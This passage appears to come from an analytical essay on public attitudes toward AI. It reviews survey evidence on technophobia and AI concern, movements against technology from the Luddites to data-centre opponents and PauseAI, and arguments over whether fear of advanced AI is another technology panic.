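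One result resembles Martin's. People who had used AI for six years or more were more afraid of a revolt than the newest users, and less technophobic than other users. Long experience might make people comfortable with technology but uneasy about where AI is heading. However, only 55 people had used AI for that long, and the study made so many comparisons that a few differences were likely to appear by chance. Neither difference remained statistically significant after correcting for this, so the researchers treated both as leads for further study.

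People who used AI had reliably higher general anxiety about it than people who didn't, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The two groups had about the same technophobia scores, so distrust of technology in general can't explain the difference in anxiety.

The researchers also recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and public institutions rather than at random, so the sample may not represent any country's population. Some figures in the study's regression table don't agree with one another, which is a reason to trust the broad pattern more than any particular number.

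### Who is worried, and why worry rose

All of these studies compare different people at a single point in time, so they can help to explain who is worried about AI but not why more people became worried.

Suppose that 20 people in every 100 distrust technology in general. In 2021, 53% of them are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 33% of everybody else. By 2023, both figures have risen by 15 points. (These numbers are invented, but the totals match the Pew Research Center's.)

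| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust technology (20 people in 100) | 53% concerned | 68% concerned |
| Everybody else (80 people in 100) | 33% concerned | 48% concerned |
| Everyone | 37% concerned | 52% concerned |

In both years, distrust of technology predicts concern well: distrustful people are 20 percentage points more likely to be concerned. But distrust explains none of the rise in concern, since there are as many distrustful people as before and concern rose by the same amount in both groups. Something that affected both groups must have caused the rise. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. It would never appear as a predictor in a single survey because it happened to everyone at once.

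Distrust could have caused the rise if many more people had become distrustful. In this example, the distrustful share would have had to grow from 20% to 95% if both groups had kept their 2021 levels of concern. Distrustful people might also have reacted more strongly to ChatGPT than others did. But even if all of them had become concerned and nobody else had changed, the share of people concerned would have reached only 46%. At least part of the rise must have come from people who don't distrust technology in general.

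A similar calculation is possible with real numbers from the secular countries, where one SD less optimism goes with a view of AI that is 14.3 points less favourable. Average optimism would therefore have had to fall by about one SD (15 ÷ 14.3) to produce a 15-point rise in concern.

That would be a very large change. If optimism follows a bell curve, the average American would have had to become as pessimistic about technology as someone who was previously more pessimistic than five in six Americans. The change would also be about twice the gap in techno-scepticism between the American public and the AI students. Nothing in the surveys suggests a change that large. The share of Americans who think science has had a mostly positive effect on society fell from 73% in January 2019 to 57% in October 2023. On a bell curve, that is a drop of about 0.44 SD, which would predict a rise in concern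 of about 6 points, less than half of the actual rise. Even 6 points is probably too high, because the fall took nearly five years and much of it came from disputes over the pandemic.

The calculation also gives strange results by age group. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 13 points among Americans under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. To explain these changes, optimism about technology would have had to fall by about 0.9 SD in the younger group and rise by about 0.8 SD in the older one.

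These figures are only illustrative. The World Values Survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, while Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about it and let them answer "equally". Someone can think AI is good for humanity and still be more concerned than excited about it. The slope is also an average for ten countries, so the American figure may be higher or lower. Most importantly, the slope compares optimistic people with pessimistic people and does not show what would happen if the same person became more pessimistic.

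The last problem could make the calculation wrong in either direction. If pessimism about technology doesn't cause dislike of AI, even a one-SD fall in faith in technology would not have raised concern. If it does, and also lowers trust in institutions or experts, the slope would understate its effect, because the researchers controlled for those attitudes. The calculation can still serve as a check on the claim that Americans turned against AI because they turned against technology. That explanation would require a very large loss of faith in technology between 2021 and 2023, and the surveys don't show one.

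### What correlation cannot settle

A correlation between distrust of technology and dislike of AI could arise in at least three ways. Distrust of technology might lead people to dislike AI. Dislike of AI might lead people to distrust technology, if AI is what they now think of when a pollster mentions technology. Or something else might cause both. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff found that lonely people and people with anti-establishment attitudes tended to have more negative views of technology. Someone who feels ignored by powerful people might dislike both social media and AI for that reason, without either attitude causing the other.

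O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about values before mentioning AI, so that thoughts of AI would not influence the answers. Their model assumes that values shape views of AI and not the reverse because, they argued, AI was not yet prominent enough in public debate to change people's basic values. That argument was reasonable in 2021, but it is much harder to defend now that about half of American adults use chatbots and most think AI is developing too fast.

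Following the same people over several years could help show whether distrust of technology leads to worry about AI. The evidence would favour that explanation if people who distrusted technology in 2026 became more worried about AI by 2028, while worry about AI did not predict later distrust. An experiment could go further by randomly assigning people to read about the harms of smartphones or about something unrelated, and then asking all of them about AI. If the smartphone readers were more negative about AI than the others, distrust of one technology would have spread to another.

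### The missing test

For judging whether distrust of technology helps AI safety advocacy, the bigger gap is that none of these studies tests whether people who distrust technology are more likely to fear losing control of advanced AI. *Conditional Values* predicts whether people think AI is good for humanity. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues predict support for using, managing and regulating it. Palm and colleagues predict a concern score, and only one of its eight items, the possibility that robots become conscious, is close to Martin's fear.

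The test would not be difficult. A pollster would first measure distrust of technology with several statements that don't mention AI, some of them favourable to technology. Later in the survey, people would answer Question A, about how fast companies should bring in today's AI, and Question B, about how fast companies should build far more capable AI. The pollster would then compare how well distrust predicts answering "more slowly" to each question.

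If distrust of technology predicts people's answers about daily life and about advanced AI equally well, concern about advanced AI may be mostly another form of general distrust. If it predicts only their answers about daily life, distrust and concern about advanced AI are nearly unrelated.

Researchers should also look for a curve, because an ordinary correlation measures only a straight-line relationship. Suppose that half of the most distrustful fifth of the public wants advanced AI built more slowly, and so does half of the most enthusiastic fifth, but only 20% of the people in between. People at both extremes would be much more likely than those in the middle to want a slowdown, yet the correlation would be about zero. An analyst might then wrongly report that attitudes to technology are unrelated to views on AI.

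Two of the research teams may already have the data for a rough version of such a test. In DC Journal, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff report that 40% of respondents saw AI as a threat to humanity, 33% did not and 27% were unsure. They could check how well the social media and modernity parts of their scale, without the part about AI, predict those answers. Uğur and Dursun have scores for both technophobia and fear of a machine revolt from the same 1,151 people, but their regression modeled general anxiety about AI and included neither score. Rerunning it with fear of a revolt as the outcome and technophobia among the predictors would give a first answer, at least for the people they surveyed.

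## Movements against technology and what each opposes

Organised groups are in some ways easier to interpret than individual survey respondents, because they publish their demands and anyone can see what they do when those demands are met. Four questions reveal most of the differences between movements.

1. What exactly does it oppose?
2. On what grounds?
3. What does it demand?
4. What would satisfy it?

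A movement's demand can be quite different from what would satisfy it. Suppose a supermarket replaces half its tills with self-checkouts, and two groups picket it with the same placard, "Take them out". One group wants the machines removed whatever the shop offers, while the other, the cashiers' union, will stop picketing once the shop guarantees everybody's hours. Sometimes only an actual offer shows which kind of group is protesting, so any account of what would satisfy a young movement may be a guess.

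### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machinery at night and signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. The movement began with the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who earned their living on the stocking frame, a knitting machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected to employers who paid less than the customary rate, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap cloth for cut-up stockings that soon fell apart. Frame-breakers often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed price.

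The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The Lowy Institute uses the same phrase and says the Luddites first sought negotiation, regulation and protection, and that only some of them turned to violence after repeated failure. In Nottinghamshire, however, lobbying and violence overlapped. The knitters' committee was still lobbying for a law to regulate the trade in 1812, a year after the frame-breaking began. The House of Lords rejected the bill.

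The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand with heavy shears, are a harder case. They attacked shearing frames that did the same job with far fewer men. In Harvard University's *You take AI, I’ll take my iPod (if I can find it)*, the technology analyst Sara Watson says the Luddites were resisting the loss of jobs and social support rather than the machines themselves. That describes the knitters well. But for a cropper, opposing the loss of his job was nearly the same as opposing the machine, since fair wages for whoever ran the frame would not have helped him.

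Historians also disagree about how far the Luddites' aims went. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) finds revolutionary politics among some of them, while Hobsbawm sees mainly wage bargaining. Neither describes people who hated machinery in general. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, quoted by jasmi.news, offers a reason why people resist some technologies and not others. Weavers resisted the power loom because it took over their jobs, while nobody rioted against the telescope because it let people do something new and put few of them out of work.

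"Luddite" now means somebody who dislikes or can't use new technology, though many of the original Luddites were skilled machine knitters. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and people probably remembered the machine-breaking and hangings more easily than the dispute over the price of stockings. In his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures*, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", although they had not broken machines or lost jobs to them. He meant that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution.

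### Neo-Luddites and the people who want the system dismantled

The psychologist Chellis Glendinning reclaimed the name "Luddite" in "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", which the magazine *Utne Reader* published in 1990. Her first principle is that neo-Luddites are not against technology. She argues that all technologies are political and that people should judge them by their effects on communities and life on earth, as well as by their convenience to the user. She also calls for society to dismantle nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with genetic engineering and television, and to develop community-scale technologies such as solar and wind power. So she opposes particular technologies and favours others, but the list she opposes is long and would probably rule out even older phones.

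Kirkpatrick Sale opposed industrial civilisation as a whole in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), and smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage to make the point. He also bet Kevin Kelly, an editor at the technology magazine *Wired*, $1,000 that by 2020 industrial society would have collapsed through a currency crash, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. The judge they chose ruled for Kelly. Movements rarely state so precisely what would prove them wrong, though losing the bet did not change Sale's mind about industrial society.

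Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, opposed the same thing as Sale and killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. Anti-Tech Revolution has the same aim but rejects violence. The four questions rightly leave out method because, as this pair shows, how sweeping a person's objection is tells you little about whether they will hurt anybody. The Lowy Institute warns that treating every critic of technology as a potential extremist damages both public debate and the policing of real extremists.

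A less organised version of the same objection appears in Paul Kingsnorth's bestseller *Against the Machine* (2025), which argues that a technological and capitalist apparatus is hollowing out civilisation and causing a spiritual crisis. Dee (2026), in *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, says that writers in his circle really do object to all or most technology, and offers the smallpox vaccine, eyeglasses and water filtration as counterexamples. Kingsnorth's defenders could answer that he opposes the system, and that one may be grateful for a vaccine without admiring the civilisation that made it. But they would then need a way to tell the good parts from the bad, and Dee thinks they have none. She prefers the approach of the social critic Ivan Illich, who asked at what point a tool stops serving people and starts requiring people to serve it, a test that some machines would pass.

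Little short of a different civilisation would meet the demands of Sale, Anti-Tech Revolution or Kingsnorth's followers with more sweeping views. A ban on the most advanced AI systems would leave in place nearly everything they object to. Such people also appear to be few, since surveys find that fewer than one in ten Americans are hostile to science or technology on balance.

### Young people who call themselves Luddites

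The Luddite Club began with a group of Brooklyn teenagers who gave up their smartphones and met in a park to read and draw. Stening (2026), in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, notes that the *Wall Street Journal* has declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer" and that the technology investor David Friedberg uses "Luddite" as an insult. Neither his use of the word nor the teenagers' adoption of it as a name has much to do with wages.

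These young people mostly oppose the smartphone and the social media feed. Watson describes people hunting for vintage iPods, carrying phones with very few functions, and building "cyberdecks", which are custom computers housed in suitcases or handbags. People who build their own computers are not technophobes. Watson thinks they share a desire to control their own devices and a refusal of the platforms' business model, and some of the trend is also fashion. The outdoor clothing company L.L.Bean, for example, sells a bag embroidered with the word "analog".

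They make modest demands or none. Most are changing their own habits, and many might be satisfied with a phone that did what they wanted without distracting them.

AI adds a more serious grievance. Alberto summarises an April 2026 Gallup survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 31% said AI made them angry, up nine points in a year, and 22% said it made them excited, down 14 points. Their use of AI barely changed. Among bachelor's degree students, 42% had reconsidered their choice of subject because of AI, which is much closer to the croppers' position than giving up Instagram is.

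### Religious objections

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys that linked higher religiosity to negative attitudes toward AI. The first, of a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, linked greater religiosity to anxiety about AI. The second asked 411 religious Americans how much they saw AI as a threat and tested three possible explanations: moral progressivism, the belief that God created people in his own image, and an aversion to "playing God". The study suggests that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may help to explain the link.

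International surveys seem to contradict this, but they compare countries, while the new study compares people within one. Dong and colleagues found no significant link between a country's religiosity and its fear of AI, and *Conditional Values* found that religious and traditional countries liked AI best. Egypt could be both more devout and more hopeful about AI than Sweden, even if the most devout people in each country were the most worried. The American sample also contained only religious people, so it can't show whether believers as a group worry more than atheists.

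An aversion to playing God applies only to some technologies. It would make someone uneasy about cloning, gene editing and perhaps a machine that seems to think, but not about a dishwasher. Such a person might oppose Martin, who hopes for gene therapy, more stubbornly than Joan would. Other religious objections concern how people use machines. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, and because AI now raises new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Protecting workers would partly meet that objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that making artificial minds is itself a kind of blasphemy.

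### Artists, unions and national conservatives

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Screenwriters feared that studios would use software to draft scripts and then pay writers less to revise them. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI can't count as a writer, studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers, and studios can't require writers to use AI. Writers may still use it if the company agrees. All four questions therefore have clear answers in this case, and the union accepted terms that left the technology in place.

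The president of the American dockworkers' union demanded a guarantee against any automation at East and Gulf Coast ports, but the contract the union accepted in early 2025 protects jobs and allows some new machinery under certain conditions.

Artists and authors often object to companies that train AI on their work without permission, credit or payment. Money can settle part of this objection. In 2025, authors who sued the AI company Anthropic over pirated copies of their books agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. But payment can't satisfy people who think a machine-made picture is worthless or dishonest regardless of what the original artists were paid. Licence fees wouldn't end the "witchhunts among creatives" that jasmi.news describes, which target colleagues who use AI.

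National conservatives, who want the government to defend the nation, the family and traditional morality against global markets, have several grounds for opposing particular technologies. Senator Josh Hawley told their 2025 conference that only humans should drive cars and trucks, an argument about work and human dignity similar to that of the Yorkshire croppers. Other national conservatives attack transhumanism, the wish to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and so disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, who support augmenting human intelligence. Hawley has also sponsored a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit their most advanced AI systems to federal testing. It is hard to say what would satisfy the movement, because a ban on chatbot companions for children, a protected trucking industry and compulsory tests for advanced AI would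 each please a different part of it.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and much of the internet, is the biggest of the present movements and the one with the best polling. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% opposed one in their local area, including 48% who strongly opposed it. In response to a similarly worded question about nuclear power plants, 53% opposed one nearby. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

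Opposition to data centres is also new. Change Research surveyed American voters for *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), and Marquette Law School (2026) surveyed voters in Wisconsin. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against* (Halper, Clement and colleagues) reports a Washington Post–Schar School poll of Virginia, which has more groups fighting data centres than any other state.

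| Poll | What it measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halper and colleagues | Comfortable with a new data centre in their community | 69% (2023) | 35% (March 2026) |
| Change Research | Opposed to building them in their local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Marquette Law School | Thought the costs outweigh the benefits | 55% (October 2025) | 78% (August 2026) |

In Marquette University's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026), the poll's director calls this one of the most sudden changes in opinion the poll has recorded in 14 years. The October question differed slightly by mentioning that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition, but the later polls shared the same wording and still show a rise from 70% to 78%. In October, Republicans, independents and Democrats in Wisconsin gave nearly the same answers.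 By August, 64% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

General distrust of technology is very unlikely to have caused this change, because nothing suggests that such distrust more than doubled in 13 months. In the Change Research polls, about a third of the net rise in local opposition matches a fall in the share of respondents with no opinion, and the rest matches a fall in support. Voters who had barely thought about data centres in early 2025 were hearing about them at public meetings a year later.

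People who oppose a data center usually cite the effects it would have on the place where they live. In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

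The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults with a similar result. The environment was the most common concern, at 28%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Since 65% opposed a local data centre, the distrustful group made up at most about a fifth of the opponents.

It is less clear which local worry matters most. In the Virginia poll, 57% thought data centres were making home energy bills worse, and in December 2025, 88% of Change Research's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about energy prices. But Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that judgements about life in the community mattered more than electricity prices. Gallup's figures fit that finding better. Among people who worried about the availability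 and cost of energy, 73% opposed a data centre, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, with 78% of those who worried opposed and 52% of those who didn't.

Some observers think opposition to data centres is really opposition to AI. Alberto calls data centres the physical form of an abstract anxiety about the technology, and Watson thinks they attract resistance because they are the part of AI that appears in people's towns. Residents can also vote against a data centre, which they can't do with an AI model. In a small experiment, Change Research told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI, and others only that they store and process data. Local opposition was almost the same in both groups. AI may not be the reason for the opposition, or voters may already have known by April 2026 that data centres power AI.

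The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) has better evidence. Between two surveys about four months apart, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If growing fear of AI had driven this rise, the second figure should have risen too.

On 3 November 2026, voters made many of these decisions directly. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts 40 of 41, so the total depends on which measures are included. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of land for a data centre, though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

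Lundry reads the election as a vote about the cost of living, in which data centres were the part voters could see. Truthout cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56% called data centres and AI a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the poll asked about the two together, so it can't show how much each mattered. In August, only 5% of Wisconsin voters had named data centres as their most important issue, against 43% for inflation and the cost of living.

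Opponents of data centres want different things in different towns. Some might accept a developer that paid for its own power and water, and many would accept a site somewhere else. Two thirds of the Wisconsin voters favoured banning construction for at least a year. Sylvia Whitt, a 78-year-old Virginian in the Post–Schar story, likes the internet as much as anybody but thinks people need to go on "an internet diet", a view a little like Joan's. Moving a data centre to the next county would not address Martin's concern, because the same model would be trained there.

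### Groups that oppose advanced AI, and the attacks of April 2026

PauseAI and Stop AI oppose something narrower than AI as a whole, though Goldman (2026) calls both "anti-AI groups" in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control over them. Someone who uses AI tools at work could join PauseAI without giving them up. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses people. If engineers solved the problem of control, PauseAI would have much of what it wants, but Stop AI would still want a ban.

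Both groups had to answer for an attack in April. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), authorities allege that a 20-year-old from Texas threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco home, set fire to an exterior gate, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. According to court filings, his writings called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction".

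He pleaded not guilty in May to charges including attempted murder. His lawyer said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures and that a mental health crisis explained his actions. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that at a July hearing the lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis when he acted, and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. His writings and illness may both have contributed to his actions. According to what prosecutors and the defence had made public by July, his stated reason was the same as Martin's, but that information did not show how much of his conduct it explained.

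Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's house. jasmi.news treats this as a second attack on him, but The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco* says police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, which is not evidence of any view about AI.

In the same month, according to jasmi.news, the Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson woke to 13 gunshots and found a note at his door that read "NO DATA CENTERS". He had recently approved one in his district. The note gave no reason, and its author might have been angry about water, noise, bills, AI or Gibson himself. It is not enough evidence to attribute the shooting to opponents of AI in general, let alone to people who fear AI will cause human extinction.

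The organisations that warn about advanced AI immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) explains that he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz condemned all violence and threats of violence as immoral in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (thezvi), and added that nothing hurts a cause more.

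### Where each movement belongs

The table sorts the movements by what they oppose. Some placements are debatable because a movement's members don't all want the same thing. National conservatives could appear twice, and Joan might well attend a data centre meeting for reasons unrelated to water.

| Object | Movement | Main grounds | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all modern technology | Kirkpatrick Sale | Industrial society destroys communities and nature | Small, self-sufficient communities |
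| All or nearly all modern technology | Anti-Tech Revolution | The technological system as a whole does harm | The end of that system |
| Certain firms, machines or uses | Luddites, 1811–1816 | Wages, skill and lost work | Fair rates for the knitters, and no shearing frames for the croppers |
| Certain firms, machines or uses | Chellis Glendinning's neo-Luddites | Harm to health, communities and nature | Community-scale alternatives to a long list of technologies |
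| Certain firms, machines or uses | Young "Luddites" | Attention and control over their own devices | Simpler devices, and for some a secure career |
| Certain firms, machines or uses | Religious objectors | Human dignity, or the wrongness of playing God | Protection for workers, or a limit on what people may create |
| Certain firms, machines or uses | Artists and unions | Pay, credit, consent and jobs | Contracts and payment, for most |
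| Certain firms, machines or uses | National conservatives | Work, family, children and human nature | Unclear, since different members want different laws |
| Certain firms, machines or uses | Data-centre opponents | Water, energy, noise, bills and local life | A different site, or better terms |
| Advanced AI | PauseAI | Loss of control and catastrophe | Proof of safety and democratic control |
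| Advanced AI | Stop AI | Loss of control and extinction | A permanent ban |

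## Is fear of advanced AI another panic about new technology?

PauseAI and Stop AI object only to advanced AI, and their members may welcome every other technology. But fearing only one technology doesn't make the fear sensible. Many people who worried about television had long accepted radio. A sceptic can accept that fearing advanced AI is different from distrusting technology in general, and still think it is the latest in a long series of panics.

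The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have repeatedly feared new technologies.
2. Most of those fears proved false.
3. Fear of advanced AI resembles them.
4. So fear of advanced AI is probably false too.

Dismissing fear of advanced AI as another panic because past fears proved unfounded is like ignoring a car alarm because the last fifty were false. A track record can only make the conclusion probable, and how probable depends on which past fears it includes.

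### Three versions of the argument

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made a well-known version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. But he accepts that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He objects that panic inflates reasonable concerns, making it harder to deal with serious dangers.

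Four months later, he was less careful in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he called a 60-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. That groups Yudkowsky and Soares with opponents of nuclear power, although both champion it, as he does. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admired the optimism but complained that Andreessen cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed.

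*Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, a 2024 book by Atkinson and Moschella, collects the evidence for the first two premises. Both work with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. The book's examples of past scares include doctors' belief that bicycling might drive women insane, a claim that radio waves caused hurricanes, and a 1981 warning that the Sony Walkman was "mind altering". Atkinson and Moschella hope that in 30 or 40 years people will find today's fears about AI just as silly. They also say that regulators have a role and that some criticism of technology companies is fair.

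The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, accepts that old fears about technology could be justified. He says new technologies nearly always cause problems: farming led to local overpopulation, industry to pollution, and nuclear physics to weapons that could destroy civilisation. But he asks how many of these technologies people wish had never been invented. He thinks it makes sense to be warier of new technologies than old ones, because nobody knows yet what the new ones will do, but he expects society to adapt, as it has before.

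Smith spends much of the essay on weak complaints about AI, especially about its water use. He cites a calculation that all American data centres together, most of them serving the ordinary internet, consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023. That is a good answer to some of the people who worry about AI in daily life, but it doesn't address Martin's concern, and Smith doesn't discuss loss of control.

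### People did not fear everything

Those who see fear of AI as another technology panic disagree about how often new technologies have caused panics. Andreessen counts the internet among the technologies that did, while Atkinson and Moschella say it met virtually no opposition when it reached the public in the 1990s. They add that Americans were often ecstatic about technology for most of the country's history, citing admiring book titles from the 1860s to the 1920s. Smith likewise says Americans largely embraced the computer, television, air travel and the car.

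Both accounts could be partly right, since some people complain about almost anything new, and a researcher who looks long enough can find alarmed newspaper articles about it. But if people greeted the internet with enthusiasm and greet AI with dread, a general habit of panicking can't be the whole explanation. Atkinson and Moschella notice this and look for the rest of the explanation in American society, in resentment of the rich, scapegoating, and the money that foundations give to critics of technology. Another possibility is that people see something in AI that they didn't see in the internet, and that some of them are right.

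### How people judge inventions older than themselves

Psychologists have found some evidence for a habit of this kind. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, ran four studies with 2,454 American adults. In the first, they described aerogel, a real but little-known ultralight material, and told each person that it was invented either 15 years before or 15 years after they were born. People who were told it was invented before their birth rated its effect on society more favourably.

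The other three studies used real inventions, more than 60 according to *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?*, a 2022 Nautilus interview with Fisher. According to Klement's *Good old times, innovation edition*, participants saw the year of each invention and a link to its Wikipedia article, and rated its influence from −3 to +3. The older people had been when a technology appeared, the worse they rated it. Smiley and Fisher say this pattern holds whatever the actual risks of a technology, and that people view inventions from before their earliest memories more favorably.

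The aerogel result is the cleanest evidence, because the groups differed only in the date they were given, but it is shaky. *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher* (Wu, 2025), an unpublished repeat of the experiment with 396 people, found a gap of 0.10 SD, compared with 0.25 SD in the original, and a gap that small could be due to chance. This doesn't refute the original, because a study of that size would miss a true effect of 0.25 SD about three times in ten. Wu also thinks that people who had heard of aerogel may not have believed the date. If the effect exists, it is probably small.

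The theory also fits opinion on AI badly. If people dislike whatever arrives late in their lives, older people should dislike AI most. But in 2026 concern was higher among Americans under 30 than among those aged 50 to 64, and in YouGov's survey the over-65s, who remember life without home computers, liked computers more than the under-30s did. Fisher warns that any single technology may depart from the overall pattern, so these exceptions don't refute the theory, but they make it a poor explanation of why young people have turned against AI.

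### Explaining a fear does not refute it

Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, studied which technologies and social changes people think corrupt the young. In the published version, people rated newer items as more corrupting than older ones, with a strong correlation of 0.67 between an item's date and its rating. The items included long hair and not going to church, so the pattern isn't limited to technology. Protzko and Schooler say they make no claim about whether any of these things does harm.

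If people would be uneasy about any new technology, safe or dangerous, then their unease about AI is not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. To judge the danger, we have to examine the arguments about loss of control.

People may also be biased in favor of old technology, and so too calm about inventions older than themselves. Fisher grew up with television and never questioned it, but as a parent he would swap those hours for playing the piano. Optimists about AI also have motives that could bias them. Andreessen's firm, for example, profits if AI does well.

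A better use of the psychology is to make people check their own reasoning. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord devised a "reversal test" to counter reflexive opposition to drugs or other methods that make people cleverer. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes the test, in which anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad must consider whether less would be good. If not, they need a reason to think the present amount happens to be about right.

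The test applies to Martin, who doesn't want AI to be weaker than it is today but objects to making it much stronger. His reason is that people can still correct or switch off today's systems and may not be able to do so with later ones. He may be wrong, but his objection is more than a preference for whatever already exists.

### Which old warnings count

In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old scares that Andreessen recommends. There are several possible examples. The table's warnings about bicycles, radio and photographs come from Atkinson and Moschella, who present all three as amusing.

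| Warning | Who gave it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycling could drive women insane | Doctors | It didn't |
| Radio waves cause hurricanes | Early critics of radio | They don't |
| "Photographs are made to lie" | An 1897 article | Some are |
| Asbestos dust harms workers | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, 1898 | It killed many thousands, and Britain banned the last type in 1999 |
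| Leaded petrol will poison the public | Yandell Henderson, a physiologist, 1920s | It did, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021 |
| Atomic bombs will start an arms race | The Franck Report, by scientists on the bomb project, 1945 | They did |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Paul Ehrlich, a biologist, 1968 | Famines killed far fewer |
| Gene-splicing might create dangerous microbes | Molecular biologists, 1974 | No such disaster followed, and officials relaxed the rules |

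A different choice of eight warnings could give a different score, so the table can't show how often warnings come true. It does show that a collection of funny mistakes is a biased sample, because it leaves out warnings that proved right, such as Lucy Deane's.

Deane and Henderson were specialists who could explain how the harm would happen, and the hurricane theorists could not. To see why this matters, suppose a full record had 100 warnings (the numbers are invented). Specialists who described a mechanism gave 20 of them, and 8 came true. Other people gave 80, and 2 came true. The overall success rate is 10%, but the specialists' rate is 40%, so it matters a lot which group the warnings about advanced AI belong in. Some of them come from leading researchers who describe a mechanism, which suggests the specialist group. But Ehrlich was also a specialist who described a mechanism, and his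 warning did not come true. Deane could also examine the dust and the sick workers, while no one has yet built the kind of system these researchers fear.

Some fears also look false because people acted on them. Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress blog, attributes the lack of injuries in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident partly to containment structures and other safety engineering. Someone who knew only that nobody was hurt might conclude that the engineers who insisted on containment had panicked.

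No technology has wiped out humanity, but people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, so this doesn't show whether the danger was small or large. Near misses are better evidence, such as the 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles.

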